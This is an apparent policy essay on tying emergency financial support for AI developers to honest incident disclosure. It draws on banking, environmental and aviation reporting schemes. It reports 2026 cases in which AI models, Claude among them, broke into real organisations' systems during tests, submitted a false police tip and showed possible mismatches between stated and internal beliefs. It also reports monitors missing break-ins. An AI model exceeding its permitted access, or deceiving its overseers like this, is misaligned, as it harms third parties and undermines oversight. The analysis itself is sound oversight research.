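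The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must also certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that, to their knowledge, it contains no material misstatement or misleading omission, and that the company has procedures for getting material information to them. Anthropic's officers will therefore regularly sign a statement somewhat like the one a disclosure condition would require.

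Their certificates cover only what would matter to investors. An incident that cost $5 million to fix would hardly matter to investors in a company of Anthropic's size, but it could put the developer in the opening case out of business. That developer gets its money from private investors and a cloud company, so it doesn't file these reports.

### The disclosures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers admitted that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI was the first, disclosing on 21 July that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

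Two days later Anthropic began looking through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside company, was connected by mistake. In six of the runs, or about one in 23,500, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

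Anthropic acted quickly once it started looking. It identified the three incidents on 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. But the earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, and would probably never have found out if Anthropic had not told them.

The first search also missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of test runs it had wrongly left out, while collecting records for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other incidents of similar severity. It had agreed to give METR broad access to its records and to let its employees share confidential information. Anthropic found the break-in because it was preparing for this outside review, before METR had examined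 anything.

On 30 July, Anthropic's chief executive could have truthfully attested that the company had reported every serious incident it knew of, assuming these break-ins counted. An attestation that there had been only three would have been false, although nobody at Anthropic knew it. An attestation signed in June that there had been none would also have been false, and also made in good faith.

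Anthropic's description of the incidents also changed. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (roughly, models not acting as their developers intend). By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that its own claims about what they believed had been too strong. It also found weak evidence that one model's internal state didn't match its stated belief that it was in a simulation.

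This new evidence bears on whether California's law applied. Anthropic probably had no duty to report the incidents to California, because it found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. A lawyer would have found it easier to rule out deception in July than in September. A developer can evidently reclassify an incident honestly, and in a way that makes the developer look worse.

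Other incidents came to light in other ways:

| Incident | Who found it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins during tests, the earliest in April | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about three months to find, then six days to publish |
| A break-in in January | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | About seven months to find, then several weeks to publish |
| Unauthorised actions by Claude in a UK government test | The UK AI Security Institute | The institute reported it on 4 August |
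| A false tip to the Philadelphia police in July | Anthropic | About two months to find and report to the police |

The British case appears in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Unlike in the other cases, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and a government body found and reported the problem. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

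*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October, described unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In the Philadelphia case, a small Claude model submitted an invented tip to a police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic called the impact of the incidents minimal. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

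None of these incidents seems to have met California's definition, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. The European code is harder to apply, partly because some of the models were unreleased. Reports to regulators are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer that published an account also filed a report.

The public disclosures were therefore largely voluntary, and they led to further searches. Anthropic looked for break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure, and then urged other developers to look too. If OpenAI had kept quiet because it expected to need a clean record, Anthropic might not have found its own break-ins, and the organisations it warned would still not have known about them.

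### Known cases of silence

OpenAI's 2023 breach is the clearest example of a leading developer choosing not to disclose a security incident. According to The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

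People who knew the facts deliberately chose not to disclose the breach, but that may not have broken any reporting law. OpenAI was a private company, and none of the four AI laws existed yet. Even the current state laws would not require a report of the breach, because the hacker took no model weights and nobody was hurt. A disclosure condition based on those laws would not have revealed it.

In a separate incident in March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and some payment details. OpenAI took the service offline and published an explanation within days. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations, including failing to notify the authority of the breach. OpenAI challenged the decision in court. If the finding is correct, OpenAI broke a duty to report a breach it had already made public.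 A disclosure condition that counted only reports to regulators would treat this the same as keeping the breach secret.

In June 2024 a group of current and former staff, mostly from OpenAI, made broader accusations in an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The California State Assembly quotes the letter's complaints that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks. The letter did not describe a particular hidden incident.

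One of its signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users in India without first getting approval from a safety board that the two companies shared. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the test had used the model, but the company later found that it had. The denial may have been an honest mistake. A spokesman relies on colleagues for such facts, as does an officer who signs a safety attestation.

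Other whistleblowers complained to the SEC in 2024 that OpenAI's employment agreements discouraged staff from taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' rights to make such disclosures. California's new law bans contracts that stop the employees it covers from reporting serious dangers.

### Incidents that nobody detects

An officer can't truthfully attest that something didn't happen if the company had no way of noticing it. Anthropic gave an unusually clear example in one of its risk reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, some of the company's safeguards did not run for about 11 months on conversations between its models and a large group of outside contractors, and logging was off too.

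There may have been no serious incident in those conversations, but without logs an officer would have little basis for saying so. The officer could honestly attest only that the company knew of no incident and had not kept the records that would have shown one. A clean-record condition does not allow for that answer.

Better monitoring helps only partly. When Anthropic tested several monitoring systems on records of its break-ins, some caught all of the main ones, but one type missed the most serious. A company that relied on that type alone could have searched diligently, found nothing and signed a safety attestation in good faith.

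### Why counts of incidents cannot measure concealment

Suppose $N$ incidents occur, the developer detects a share $d$ of them and reports a share $r$ of those it detects. The number of reports is

$$R = N \times d \times r$$

The public sees only $R$. The rate of concealment is $1 - r$, and the same number of reports can fit almost any value of it. For example, 12 reports could come from any of these developers:

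| Incidents | Share detected | Share of those reported | Reports | Concealed | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 60% | 50% | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| 120 | 10% | 100% | 12 | 0 | 108 |

The second developer hides half of what it finds. The third reports everything it finds, but has a much bigger safety problem that it hasn't noticed. If it monitored better, it would report more, and someone counting reports might think it had become more dangerous.

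A second, independent list of incidents would help. California may be able to build one, because Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center runs a portal that takes confidential reports from the public as well as from developers. The state could then estimate how many incidents developers leave out, using the method biologists use to count fish. Suppose developers report 12 incidents and the public reports 10, and six appear on both lists. Developers reported six of the public's 10 incidents, which suggests that they report about 60% of all incidents. The total would then be about 20, of which developers left out about eight.

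The true total is probably higher than this estimate, because both lists will tend to contain the most conspicuous incidents. The organisations that Claude broke into, for example, had noticed nothing, so they could not have put anything on the public's list. The method also can't show whether developers concealed the eight missing incidents or didn't know about them. Only internal records, such as the engineers' memo, could show that.

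In accounting, Rice and Weber could use later corrections to identify weaknesses that companies had not reported. AI has no routine equivalent, although a court case, a breach at a victim or a change of management could sometimes reveal what a developer had not reported.

California is due to publish its first annual summary of critical safety incidents from January 2027, New York from January 2028, and Illinois by January 2029. All three summaries will be anonymised and aggregated, so nobody outside government will be able to compare a developer's reports with its finances. The definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow that California's first summary could show none for a year in which four leading developers admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

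### Financial distress and concealment

None of the disclosures, whistleblower accounts or official findings above describes an AI developer hiding an incident because it was short of money or because support was conditional on its safety record. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because no known rescuer has asked a developer for a safety attestation, few large developers have come close to failing, and a well-hidden incident would not be in the public record. Character.AI went bankrupt, but the harms its users' families alleged were already public.

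The companies that made the 2026 disclosures were among the richest in the industry. Anthropic published its reports in the months before its share offering, when bad news could have hurt the price. But a company about to sell shares to the public also has a strong legal reason to be frank, because buyers can sue over a material omission from the offering documents without proving intent to deceive. A developer looking for a private loan faces much less scrutiny.

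OpenAI was not in distress either when it kept quiet about the 2023 breach. Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in the company that January.

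## How to write conditions that encourage disclosure

No rescuer is publicly known to have asked an AI developer for a safety attestation, so the first agency to do so can choose the wording and timing. The best time to ask is long before the developer runs short of cash, when admitting a break-in would not decide whether the company survives.

### Qualifying before a crisis

A bank that may one day need the discount window can do most of the paperwork in advance. It signs the borrowing agreements and pledges assets, usually loans. The Fed then checks its legal claim to them and works out how much it would lend against each. The Federal Reserve's *Discount Window Readiness* reports that 5,418 of 9,537 banks and credit unions had signed up by the end of 2023. Only 2,917 had pledged anything, but together they could have borrowed about $2.8 trillion, a third more than a year earlier. The bank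 failures in spring 2023 had presumably persuaded some of them to prepare. According to the US Treasury, Silicon Valley Bank and two others that failed that year owned plenty of good securities but had not pledged all of them in advance or tested their access to the window.

Carlson and Styczynski (2025), in *Pre-Pledged Collateral and Likelihood of Discount Window Use*, examined 79,957 sudden drops in institutions' reserves. Institutions borrowed from the discount window in only about 4% of these cases. Having already pledged securities raised the likelihood of borrowing by about 5 percentage points, and by about 10 if reserves were low relative to assets. Pledging was voluntary, so some institutions probably pledged because they expected to borrow. Pledging also made almost no difference before March 2020, when the Fed charged a larger penalty. Pledging in advance seems to increase borrowing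 only among institutions that already find the loan attractive.

An AI developer could qualify for emergency support in a similar way. In normal times, it would show an agency its list of incidents and let an outside examiner sample its logs. If it later ran out of cash, the agency would only have to ask what had happened since the last check, so the statement the developer prepared in a hurry might cover three months instead of twelve.

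The checks would have to continue after the developer qualified. The Fed faces a similar problem when it lets some banks keep custody of the loans they have pledged, because the evidence stays with the borrower. It relies on an annual certification, the bank's own auditors and inspections whose frequency depends on risk (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Illinois audits due from 2028 could provide some of these checks for AI developers, if they turn out to cover incident reports.

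Regular checks mainly reduce concealment and deliberate ignorance, since an examiner might read the engineers' memo or ask why nobody had searched the logs. But they could also lead developers to avoid emergency support earlier, because a healthy developer might decline to qualify at all, especially if qualifying looked like planning to fail.

Banks have this worry too. *Where Collateral Sleeps* (Gorton, Ross and Ross, 2024) found that since 1995 an average of 30% of banks had mentioned assets pledged to the Fed in their annual reports, and many of those combined them with assets pledged elsewhere. The banks that did mention them tended to be riskier, and markets reacted badly when a bank began mentioning them. Yet the largest banks quietly pledge 28% of the assets they are free to pledge. If every developer above a certain size had to qualify, nobody could infer anything about a developer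 from its having qualified.

Compulsory enrolment may look like a promise of rescue. Bruegel (2026) raised a similar objection to American plans for more advance pledging, arguing that they might be too generous to banks. The agency could limit this impression by making clear that a qualified developer has passed only the safety part of the application and would still have to show that it is sound and can repay the money.

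Officials may not use even a good plan in an emergency. Large American financial firms have to file "living wills", which set out how they could fail without wider damage. Silicon Valley Bank submitted one in 2022, but according to *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026), regulators ignored the plans in March 2023 and guaranteed deposits instead, because officials in a panic prefer methods that have already worked. Zhang proposes that regulators practise using the plans on somewhat smaller institutions. An AI agency could practise by lending every qualified developer a little computing power for a day each year, following the full procedure.

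### Asking fewer questions

Until 2003 the Fed usually lent at 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points below the market rate. A bank that borrowed $100 million at half a point below market and lent it on would have made about $1,400 a night, so the Fed had to ask borrowers why they needed the money and whether they had tried elsewhere. Madigan and Nelson, in *Proposed Revision to the Federal Reserve’s Discount Window Lending Programs*, explained why these questions deterred banks from borrowing. The reviews were subjective and hard to keep consistent across twelve Reserve Banks, and banks were often unsure whether they would get a loan. Banks also had to look for money in the market first, so other banks might already know they were short.

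The Federal Reserve Board replaced the questions with an above-market interest rate. Its final rule appeared in the Federal Register in November 2002 and took effect the following January. Sound banks could get "primary credit", at first for one percentage point above the Fed's target for the market rate. Borrowing $100 million overnight would cost about $2,800 more than at the target rate, so banks had little reason to borrow this way unless they needed to. Weaker banks could apply for "secondary credit", which cost another half a point and came with closer monitoring. Under the plan that Madigan and Nelson described, the Reserve Banks would decide beforehand which banks were sound, tell each bank its status and keep that status confidential.

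The Federal Reserve's *Frequently asked questions discount window lending programs* describes how primary credit is administered as "Ordinarily no questions asked". A bank may use the money for anything, even lending it to another bank. This avoids the problem in Harrison's example, where nobody could say what a borrowed dollar had paid for.

A high interest rate can discourage a developer from borrowing money it doesn't need, but it can't show whether an AI agent broke into somebody's servers. So an agency could copy only half of the reform, by no longer asking why the developer was short of cash or how it would spend the loan, and asking only about safety. Fewer developers would then avoid applying for support because they disliked explaining their finances.

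Some would still stay away. When markets seized up in August 2007, the Fed halved the penalty, offered loans of up to 30 days and said it would view borrowing as a sign of strength, but banks borrowed little. In *Liquidity Resiliency, Financial Stability, and the Role of the Federal Reserve*, Bowman (2026), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained that disclosure and above-market rates still keep banks away. She added that each Reserve Bank still has its own rules and processes, although the 2003 reform was supposed to make them more uniform.

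### Borrowing in a group

In December 2007 the Fed tried an auction instead. The Term Auction Facility lent to the same sound banks as the discount window, against the same collateral, but it lent a fixed amount every two weeks, and all the winners paid the interest rate of the lowest successful bid. No bank could take more than a tenth of the money, so a fully subscribed auction had at least ten winners. They received the money three days after the auction, which suggested that none of them needed it immediately.

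The auction also let researchers measure stigma. Suppose the discount window charges 3.5%. If a bank bids 3.4% and wins, it pays no more than 3.4%. If it loses, it can borrow from the window at 3.5% on the day the auction money would have arrived. Bidding above 3.5% only adds the risk of paying more than the window charges. Yet Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues found in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (2011) that more than half of the participants bid above the window's rate. On average, banks were willing to pay an extra 0.44 percentage points to avoid the window, or about $340,000 on a 28-day loan of $1 billion. After Lehman Brothers collapsed, the premium was at least 1.43 points, or $1.1 million on the same loan.

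These figures are good evidence that banks disliked the window, since the loans were so similar. They don't show which feature of the auction made it more acceptable. The evidence from later years is weaker. Armantier and colleagues found that in the year after the 2023 failures, small banks borrowed more than half of their overnight money from other banks at an average of 0.13 points above the window's rate. Scott objects that these loans are unsecured while the window requires collateral, and that across all banks only 1.6% of such borrowing cost more than the window.

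The excess interest was also small. At 0.13% a year on the $1.3 billion borrowed on an average day, it comes to about $1.7 million a year, far less than the nearly $0.5 billion reported in the 2024 version of the later study.

An agency could copy the auction's schedule without the bidding. It could take applications from AI developers on fixed dates and pay a few days later, so that applying would not reveal an emergency. The developer in the opening case could wait because it has six weeks of cash, but a developer whose agent is still loose on another company's servers would need help sooner.

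The US Treasury went further in October 2008. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called the heads of nine large banks to Washington on the 13th and pressed them all to sell the government shares, for $125 billion in total. Officials had prepared a warning that if a bank refused, regulators would require it to take the capital anyway. All nine accepted that day, including Wells Fargo, whose chairman objected. The public knew which banks had taken the money but couldn't tell from that which were weak.

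That protection did not last long. Citigroup needed another $20 billion within six weeks, and the rescue programme's inspector general later criticised officials for calling all nine banks healthy when they had doubts about some. An agency that got every large AI developer to sign up on the same day should therefore say only that each had met the disclosure condition, not that each was safe.

The eight largest American banks tried something similar in March 2020, when they borrowed from the discount window together, saying they wanted to break the stigma. Armantier and colleagues found that stigma receded after that spring but had returned by the second half of 2022. The Fed had also cut its rate and started publishing borrowing figures only for the whole country instead of by district, so the banks' joint borrowing may not have caused the decline. However, a bank that had used the window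 was less likely to pay extra to avoid it later, which is another reason to let developers practise.

### The wording of the attestation

Easier access brings more developers to the point of signing, so the wording has to deal with concealment, deliberate ignorance and reclassification. A clean-record condition encourages all three. The following two-sentence clause is an original draft, for the chief executive and the officer in charge of model security to sign together:

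> We have completed the search in Schedule B and state that the company has reported to the regulator every event of a kind listed in Schedule A that it knows of or has reason to suspect, whether or not the law required a report. The agency will accept late reports filed before we sign and corrections filed within 14 days after we sign, and will not refuse, reduce or withdraw support because of what these filings disclose, provided that the company warns those affected and contains the danger.

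Schedule A would describe events in plain terms, such as "an AI system entered a computer system without the owner's permission". It should not copy California's definition, which probably doesn't cover the break-in. With the words "whether or not the law required a report", a company would gain much less by reclassifying an event. Its lawyer may still conclude that the break-in was not a serious incident, but the company would have to report it to get the loan.

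In the opening case, the company files the overdue report, warns the other company to change its password, and signs the attestation. In the decision model, honesty would be the company's better choice once the detection rate reaches 20%, compared with 100% under a clean-record condition. But the clause can't stop customers from leaving or victims from suing.

The 14 days let officers who sign falsely and regret it correct the attestation, much as the repayment window let recipients of Paycheck Protection loans return the money. The agency can promise not to withdraw the loan, but only prosecutors can decide whether to treat a corrected lie as a crime, so the agency should agree on a policy with them beforehand. The company could also sign falsely, take the money and wait to see whether anybody noticed. To prevent this, the agency could first pay two weeks of running costs, then the rest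 after the deadline for corrections.

A company that hasn't investigated is harder to deal with. The engineers suspect that the stray password also opened servers at two other companies, but nobody has checked. Their suspicion is enough to require a report under the clause, and Schedule B would require the company, before signing, to search its logs for every use of the password and question the engineers who ran the test. An examiner would discourage a careless search by repeating part of it.

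A search can be quick if the records are good. Anthropic found its first three break-ins about a day after it began looking. Under this clause, it would have had to report the fourth upon finding it, but a statement signed before then would not have been false.

Some companies will have no logs to search. Turning them all away would encourage them to make false statements, while treating them like everyone else would reward them for keeping no records. These companies could list what is missing in Schedule B, and the agency could release their money more slowly while an examiner interviewed staff and checked whatever the cloud provider had kept.

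Two officers sign because either could be unaware of the facts, as Uber's general counsel was of the 2016 breach. The officer in charge of model security is much more likely to have seen the memo. Schedule B should also require written answers from the heads of the teams that run tests, so that several people would have to lie to hide the break-in. The officers should be personally liable only for lies and for searches they knew were incomplete, so that honest officers are not afraid to sign.

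### Leniency and carelessness

A developer that knows it can confess and still be rescued may take less care. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has faced this objection since 1995, when it adopted its Audit Policy for companies that report their own violations. A company must report a violation within 21 days of discovering it and normally correct it within 60. The EPA then waives all of the punitive part of the fine if the company found the violation through a systematic audit, and 75% of it if not.

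The EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rules. Repeat offenders don't qualify, and neither do violations that caused serious actual harm. On the same principle, a developer that had saved $2 million by not isolating its test network would pay the $2 million but no punitive fine. But excluding harmful incidents would be a mistake in an emergency loan, because the agency most needs to hear about those. The regulator could fine the developer for the harm while the agency kept its promise about the loan.

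Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied facilities that had reported their own violations to the EPA. Regulators later inspected these facilities less, and the facilities improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been justified. This is encouraging evidence against the claim that leniency makes companies careless. But companies chose whether to report, and those that did may have been planning to improve anyway. Presumably few of them were weeks from bankruptcy, as a developer seeking emergency support might be.

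In an earlier study, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. Immunity from prosecution also increased reporting. Leniency therefore seems to work best when companies expect the regulator to return, and a one-off promise of leniency in a loan agreement would probably achieve less.

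The violations that companies reported were often minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that many concerned paperwork, such as missing records, rather than pollution itself. An AI agency that received 50 reports of harmless glitches and none of a break-in should suspect that developers were getting credit for candour without disclosing serious problems. A list of specific events like Schedule A would help, because a developer could not satisfy it by reporting trivial ones.

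### Confidential and public reports

After a developer reports a break-in, the agency has to decide who else should know. Confidentiality reduces the harm that reporting can do to the developer. Banks turned away from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation after newspapers printed their names, which suggests that this protection matters. But the public and other developers may need to know about a danger.

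American aviation learned this in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain on approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar approach instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but word did not reach the TWA crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976 because it has no power to punish pilots. NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its analysts read each report, sometimes call the sender for details, and then remove names and other identifying information. They send warnings to whoever can fix the problem and add many of the anonymised reports to a public database. The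 sender gets a stamped slip as proof of having reported.

The slip is useful if the FAA hears about the violation in some other way. The FAA can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot sent the report within 10 days, broke the rule inadvertently, and has had no other violation in the past five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots who were not competent to fly.

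Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent in well over a million reports, so many of them evidently trust the system. As NASA warns, the number of reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report and nobody verifies most of it. The system protects individuals but not airlines, so its closest equivalent in AI would be a channel for engineers, like the ones who wrote the memo, to report a break-in even if their employer had decided not to. This channel would give the developer another reason to disclose, since the agency might already know about the break-in.

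Secrecy could still endanger people outside the company. Aviation limits this risk by treating accidents differently from near misses. NASA passes accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates and publishes its findings. An AI agency could make a similar distinction, but the break-in would be hard to classify. It resembles a near miss because nobody was hurt, yet another company's servers are still open. The sample clause therefore requires the developer to warn those affected even if its report to the regulator stays confidential.

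Other developers need a warning too. If OpenAI had reported its July 2026 break-in only in confidence, Anthropic might not have searched its own records unless the agency had passed on the technical lesson. As a reasonable compromise, the agency could circulate an anonymous description of the fault within days and publish the developer's name later. Congress chose a similar delay for the discount window, where the Fed now names borrowers after about two years. A delay would be harder to defend if the developer was still selling the faulty product, because the public's safety should then come before the developer's privacy.

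Confidentiality could also make it easier for a developer to accept help from a competitor. If the lender is a cloud company that sells its own models, an independent examiner could read the report on the break-in and tell the company only whether the developer had met the condition. Bankers did something like this before the Fed existed. As Gorton and Tallman describe, clearing houses sent examiners into banks during a panic and announced only that a bank was solvent. The members were jointly liable for the clearing house's emergency loans, so they had good reason to make sure the examiners were thorough. To judge whether an examiner had been thorough, a cloud company would want to know who had paid for the examination.

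### Support that pays for further risk

The sample clause covers only past events. A developer could report the break-in, collect the loan and spend it on running the same agent with the same flaw, so the agency also needs conditions on future conduct. These could include keeping test agents off the internet until an examiner has approved the network, and not dismissing the people who monitor the models.

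If only developers that disclose an incident face such conditions, developers lose more by disclosing. Suppose the developer in the decision model loses 15 from the conditions, on top of the 20 it already loses by disclosing. The detection rate needed to keep it honest would rise from 20% to 35%. If every recipient had to accept the same conditions, a liar would lose the 15 as well, and the required rate would be only about 24%. It is therefore better to apply the basic conditions to every recipient and add only what is needed to contain the particular danger.

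Universal conditions may deter developers that have nothing to hide, as the restrictions on Main Street loans seem to have done. The agency should probably accept losing some of these applicants. The public should not be eager to finance a developer that would rather raise money elsewhere than keep its test agents offline for a month. A developer that has no other source of money and would cut its safety staff to survive is a harder case. A short list of conditions, published in advance, would give it less reason not to apply.

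### Only a few large developers

Most of these remedies work better when many people or companies file reports. A pilot's report is hard to trace among thousands of others, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If a regulator announced that one large developer had reported a break-in by a coding agent, journalists would quickly narrow the source to a few companies.

Banks in small Federal Reserve districts had a similar problem when the Fed still published its lending by district, because people could easily guess who had taken a big loan in a district with one big bank. Armantier and colleagues found that stigma was more common outside New York during the 2007–2008 crisis. Gorton and colleagues found that banks that made up a larger share of their district pledged less collateral to the Fed in advance. Large AI developers could well react the same way to a scheme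 that promised anonymity but could not provide it.

Combining reports from several countries over a longer period, or leaving out details such as the type of product, would make developers a little harder to identify, but would also make the reports less useful to other developers. For the largest companies, it may be more honest to assume that the name will come out and focus on ensuring that the developer doesn't lose its support when it does. The loan agreement could state this explicitly, so that the agency couldn't use bad publicity as an excuse to back out.

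The small number of developers also makes it hard to tell whether a condition works. Carlson and Styczynski had almost 80,000 observations of banks under pressure, whereas an AI agency might see two large developers in distress in a decade. It could learn more from smaller developers, because there are more of them and they fail more often, but they have fewer lawyers and may respond differently.

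Finally, the agency may be unable to turn a large developer away. If hospitals and government offices depended on the developer's models, officials would be under great pressure to rescue it even if it refused to sign, just as regulators abandoned their plans in March 2023. The developer's executives would know this, so the agency would need a penalty for refusal that it could impose while keeping the service running, such as replacing the executives and letting their successors read the memo.
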